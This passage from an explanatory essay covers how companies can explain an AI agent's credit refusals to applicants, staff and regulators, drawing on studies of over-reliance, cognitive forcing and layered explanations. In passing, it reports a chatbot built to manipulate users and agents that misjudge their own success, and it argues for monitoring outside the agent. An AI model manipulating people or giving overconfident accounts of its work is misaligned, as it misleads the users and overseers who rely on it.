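These participants could compare two reports, but an applicant gets only one letter and can't tell what a more honest one would have contained. The company therefore has to make sure it doesn't mislead applicants in order to please them. It can check the letters for faithfulness first, then use satisfaction scores only to choose among those that pass. It can still improve the letters in many ways, such as adding an apology, a clearer layout and a phone number that someone answers, without changing the reason for the refusal.

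### Raising trust and calibrating it

The phone company wants its staff to trust the agent, but this applicant needs a worker who doubts it. People rarely doubt an agent without help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

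The order in which people see information may matter as much as the explanation. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of customer reviews and found that they influenced people most when they came first and were negative. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion. A worker's screen that opens with "Refused" also puts a negative AI output first. A designer could have it open with the form and the credit file instead.

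#### Making people think first

A stronger measure is to make people think before they see the AI's answer or before they can accept it. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists interrupt people who are about to act on habit.

The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to take out to reduce the carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, they chose the ingredient to take out as follows:

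| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Across all the meals, forcing did not significantly change people's performance. Only one of the three designs made people decide before seeing the advice, and the three did not differ significantly.

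The paper's abstract reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the detailed results are milder. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither of these two differences was significant.

Later experiments had mixed results. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often. In the diabetes study by Chen and colleagues, all 108 participants answered every question alone before they saw the AI's answer. When the AI wrongly disagreed with a right answer, they still gave up that answer in 94 of 203 cases. The study had no group that saw the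 AI's answer first, so it can't show whether deciding alone prevented other mistakes.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who only identified assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than people who only considered changes, but not significantly less often than people who did neither. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in one of the paper's analyses but the lowest in another, so the result is hard to interpret. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it brought no significant improvement.

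Asking users for more effort can cancel the benefit of a warning. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A plain warning at the right moment reduced the share of the chatbot's recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the warning had no detectable benefit, though with only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest one.

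It therefore seems worth having staff decide before they see the agent's decision, but only occasionally. If a call-centre worker had to judge every application first, the company would lose most of the time the agent saves. It could instead hide the agent's decision for a random sample, perhaps one refusal in twenty, until the worker has decided. This would keep staff in practice and show the company how often they would have decided differently from the agent.

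### Completeness and clarity

A company explaining a decision to an applicant doesn't have to choose between obeying EU law and being understood, because the law itself requires an explanation that people can understand. The Court of Justice rejected both complex formulas and descriptions of every step as explanations.

A smaller conflict remains, because each factor added to a letter makes the others harder to find. How much this matters depends on how many factors the model uses. The full list above takes four sentences, but a list of 300 factors would take several pages, and the missed payment might be on the third page.

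Leaving information out of an explanation can also make it less effective. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether partial explanations would make people think harder. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Other research on completeness is inconsistent. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which complete explanations were better at gaining people's trust, and another study in which they led to over-reliance.

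The usual remedy is to explain in layers, as the Dutch data-protection authority recommends. For the phone company, the layers could be:

1. the decision, the main reason, where the information came from and how to dispute it;
2. all the data the agent used, with the effect of each item on the score;
3. the versions of the model and rules, the agent's log and the replies from outside services, which the company keeps for auditors and regulators.

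People who review agents' work seem to want an overview from which they can open the details. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for one. Only half of the people in the second study used the agent's step-by-step text. In the third study, where the new display linked its summary to that text, everyone used the text at some point.

But many readers never look past the top layer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. The top layer therefore has to include whatever would reveal a mistake. If it only mentions "your payment history", and the electricity company's name is two clicks away, most people who were refused because of someone else's bill will never discover the mistake.

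### Useful advice, gaming and trade secrets

Telling applicants what they would need to change can also show dishonest applicants what to lie about. The risk depends on who supplies the information. Applicants can't change what the credit bureau reports, but they can overstate their income on the form. If the company tells them that €4,800 a month would have been enough, some will reapply and falsely claim to earn that much. Asking for a payslip protects the company better than keeping the letter vague, since anyone can guess that a higher income helps.

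Secrecy makes more sense for fraud checks. If the agent refuses anyone whose phone has sent 12 applications in a day, fraudsters can learn from an exact explanation to stop at 11. The company can withhold the number and still tell the applicant that a fraud check led to the refusal.

For trade secrets, the question is how much of the formula a letter gives away. Suppose a competitor knows the three inputs but not their weights. It writes the point at which the decision changes as

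a × income in hundreds of euros + b × years at address + c × missed payments = d

Now it collects three letters that give exact tipping points. One tells an applicant with an income of €2,000 and one missed payment that 15 years at their address would be just enough. Another tells someone with one year and one missed payment that they need €4,800. The third tells someone with one year and no missed payments that they need €1,800. That gives three equations:

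20a + 15b + c = d

48a + b + c = d

18a + b = d

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = 2a. The third then gives d = 20a, and substituting both into the first gives c = −30a. A year at an address counts twice as much as €100 of income, and a missed payment counts 30 times as much as €100 of income, in the opposite direction. The competitor now has the company's weights up to a common scale, which is all it needs to copy the company's decisions.

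The counterfactual letter at the start of the section reveals much less. Without the missed payment the applicant would have had 51 points, but the letter doesn't show how far past the threshold that is. A larger model is also harder to copy. Copying a formula of the same kind with 30 inputs would take at least 30 exact letters, and a model whose inputs affect each other would usually take many more.

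When an applicant needs a figure, the company can round it, as long as it rounds in the safe direction. An applicant who is told "about €4,500" and returns with exactly that would score 48.5 and be refused again, while €5,000 would give them 51. If the company believes even a rounded figure reveals too much, it can use the procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet case and let an authority or court decide.

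### Explaining long tasks without wasting the time they save

The phone company uses an agent so that its staff don't have to read every application, but checking the agent's work can use up much of the time saved. In the last of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people using the standard display took an average of 3 minutes 53 seconds to judge an answer, and they were right 73% of the time. The new display saved them only 12 seconds. At the standard display's rate, a worker would need almost six and a half hours to check 100 refusals. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which is a good way to check an agent but takes up the time the agent was meant to save.

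*Less Interaction But More Explanation* proposes three kinds of explanation for agents that work through long tasks:

- **Action and process:** what the agent did, in what order and why, and which sub-agent performed each step. The phone agent's explanation might show that it fetched a credit file, matched it to the applicant by name, calculated the score and refused.
- **Uncertainty:** what the agent assumed, what it didn't know and where its result is most likely to be wrong. Here, that would include the fact that it never compared dates of birth.
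- **Coordination:** how the sub-agents divided the work, whether they were independent and how the system settled disagreements. If the scoring and fraud sub-agents both relied on the same credit file, their agreement is little better than one opinion.

Users wouldn't need all three every time. The paper suggests showing the planned steps before the agent starts, especially if mistakes would be serious, and explaining uncertainty during or after the work. It is a position paper with no experiment, but other research has tested parts of the idea.

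#### Showing what the agent did

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *From Review to Reuse*. Their software turns an agent's log into a diagram of connected steps, and users can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty people reviewed an agent's past work on tasks such as screening CVs for a job. In 15 of the 23 sessions with the diagram, they correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task, compared with 7 of 23 with only the chat. They also answered 82% of questions about the process correctly with the diagram, compared with 57% without it.

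Every task they reviewed contained a mistake, though, so someone who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The study can't show whether the diagram also makes people reject good work.

The diagram helped most when the mistake changed the shape of the process. In one task, the agent sent two groups of news articles to each other's destinations. One person in six noticed this without the diagram, and five in six with it. The diagram helped less in the CV task, where the agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe. Two in six noticed without it, and three in six with it. Using a stranger's credit file is like the mistake in the CV task, because every step looks normal and only the content is wrong.

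How people checked also mattered. Those who compared sources, such as the original request and the final output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the output. One participant likened this to reading a bank statement and assuming the summary is correct without checking each entry.

#### Showing how certain the agent is

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when the AI expresses uncertainty in words. This helps only if the AI expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex to estimate whether coding work by the same model had succeeded. On 100 tasks, they predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the actual rate was 35%. Agents that judged unfinished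 work became less confident, but their confidence fell equally whether the work would succeed or fail. Asking the agents to look for faults helped somewhat.

Newer models may be better at this, but a company shouldn't have to rely on that. It can report uncertainty it has measured, such as the share of similar refusals that staff later overturned, and list the checks the agent didn't make. A note such as "Date of birth not compared" helps a worker see what to check, whereas "92% confident" discourages them from checking at all.

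#### Showing how agents shared the work

Experiments on groups of agents have mostly tested the problem that coordination explanations are meant to solve. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed questions with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them, and their confidence rose quickly. A single dissenting agent had much less effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. Wrong advice made them abandon a right answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

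Lee and Lee recommend showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources, but they didn't test whether this helps. The experiment on openly reporting agents' disagreement comes closer to testing the remedy, although it measured trust and perceived faithfulness rather than whether people made better decisions.

#### Who should decide how much to show?

*Less Interaction But More Explanation* proposes letting people choose which explanations to see and when, to avoid overloading them. This suits people who know what they need to check. But in *AI Watchdog*, people with more trust in AI followed a manipulative chatbot more often and noticed less of what it was doing. Given the choice, the people who most need an explanation may therefore be the first to switch it off.

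The company should therefore set a minimum. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that frequent requests for confirmation interrupt the work, while a single check at the end lets mistakes build up. The phone agent could finish routine cases with a short record and stop for a staff check before any refusal where the credit file matches only by name. Staff would then spend their four minutes on the cases most likely to be wrong.

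### Which conflicts disappear when people get different explanations?

Many of these conflicts arise because one explanation is supposed to serve everyone. The applicant, the worker, the developer and the regulator can each have their own version, but this doesn't solve everything:

| Conflict | Do separate versions resolve it? |
|---|---|
| Complete or understandable | Mostly: the applicant gets the main reasons and the auditor gets the full record |
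| Open or protective of trade secrets | Mostly: a regulator can see the formula and the applicant can see its effect |
| Every step or a quick review | Partly: the developer can have the full log, but the worker still needs time to check |
| Pleasing or faithful | No: the applicant may still prefer a false reason |
| Raising trust or calibrating it | No: the same worker has to accept sound refusals and question faulty ones |
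| Useful advice or protection from gaming | No: honest and dishonest applicants get the same letter |

Separate versions can also solve a privacy problem in the last of the four letters. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger, the complete entry would show the applicant that person's date of birth and address. The applicant's version can include enough detail to recognise the mistake, while a worker compares the full details.

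The drawback of separate versions is that they have to agree. Suppose the applicant's letter gives the missed payment as the main reason for the refusal, while the worker's screen gives a short time at the address. The worker may then defend the refusal with a reason the applicant has never heard. In court, the company would have to explain which version was true.

Such contradictions can arise without dishonesty if the letter and the worker's screen use different methods to rank the factors. The company should use one method for both, save one record for each decision and produce every version from it. A program can then check each version against the record. When the credit bureau corrects an entry, the company has to update all versions together and keep the old ones to show what it told people at the time.

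The agent shouldn't write that record, because if every version came from the agent's own account, the versions would agree but could all be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that research on trust in automation traditionally treated an explanation as something a designer had made. A language-model agent produces both the behaviour and the account of it, so someone has to check the account too. For this reason, their paper cites the case for activity logs and monitoring outside the agent.

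### When testing, review or appeal works better

Some of what people want from explanations may be easier to get in other ways. Someone who wants to know whether an agent is reliable learns more from its error rate than from the reasons it gives. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly advise people to check a model's answers instead of reading its reasoning traces.

If 30 of every 1,000 refusals rested on a stranger's credit file, and a third of those applicants read their letter closely enough to object, good letters would correct ten of the mistakes and leave 20. If the company tested a sample of old refusals, it could discover the problem and forbid the agent to refuse anyone until the date of birth on the file matches the applicant's. That would prevent nearly all 30 mistakes, including those affecting people who would never complain.

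Human review is a limited alternative because reviewers face the same difficulties as anyone else who checks an agent's work. A reviewer who sees only the refusal and a plausible summary will probably uphold the refusal. Reviewers need the evidence, the authority to change the decision, and a workload small enough to leave time for each case.

An appeal lets the applicant correct the company, but it depends on knowing the reasons for the refusal. Without them, the applicant can say only that the refusal was wrong, and the reviewer has to recheck everything. An applicant who knows they were refused over a debt to an electricity company can point out that they never had an account there. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. People also need reasons to decide whether to appeal, since if the refusal was correct, they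 would do better to pay off the debt.

The choice depends largely on who can spot the mistake. A company can test for wrong dates of birth, miscalculated scores and unequal treatment of similar applicants, and it should do so before anyone complains. But its tests won't reveal facts that only the applicant knows, such as that they paid a bill in cash and still have the receipt. To learn about the receipt, the company has to tell the applicant which bill it thinks they missed.
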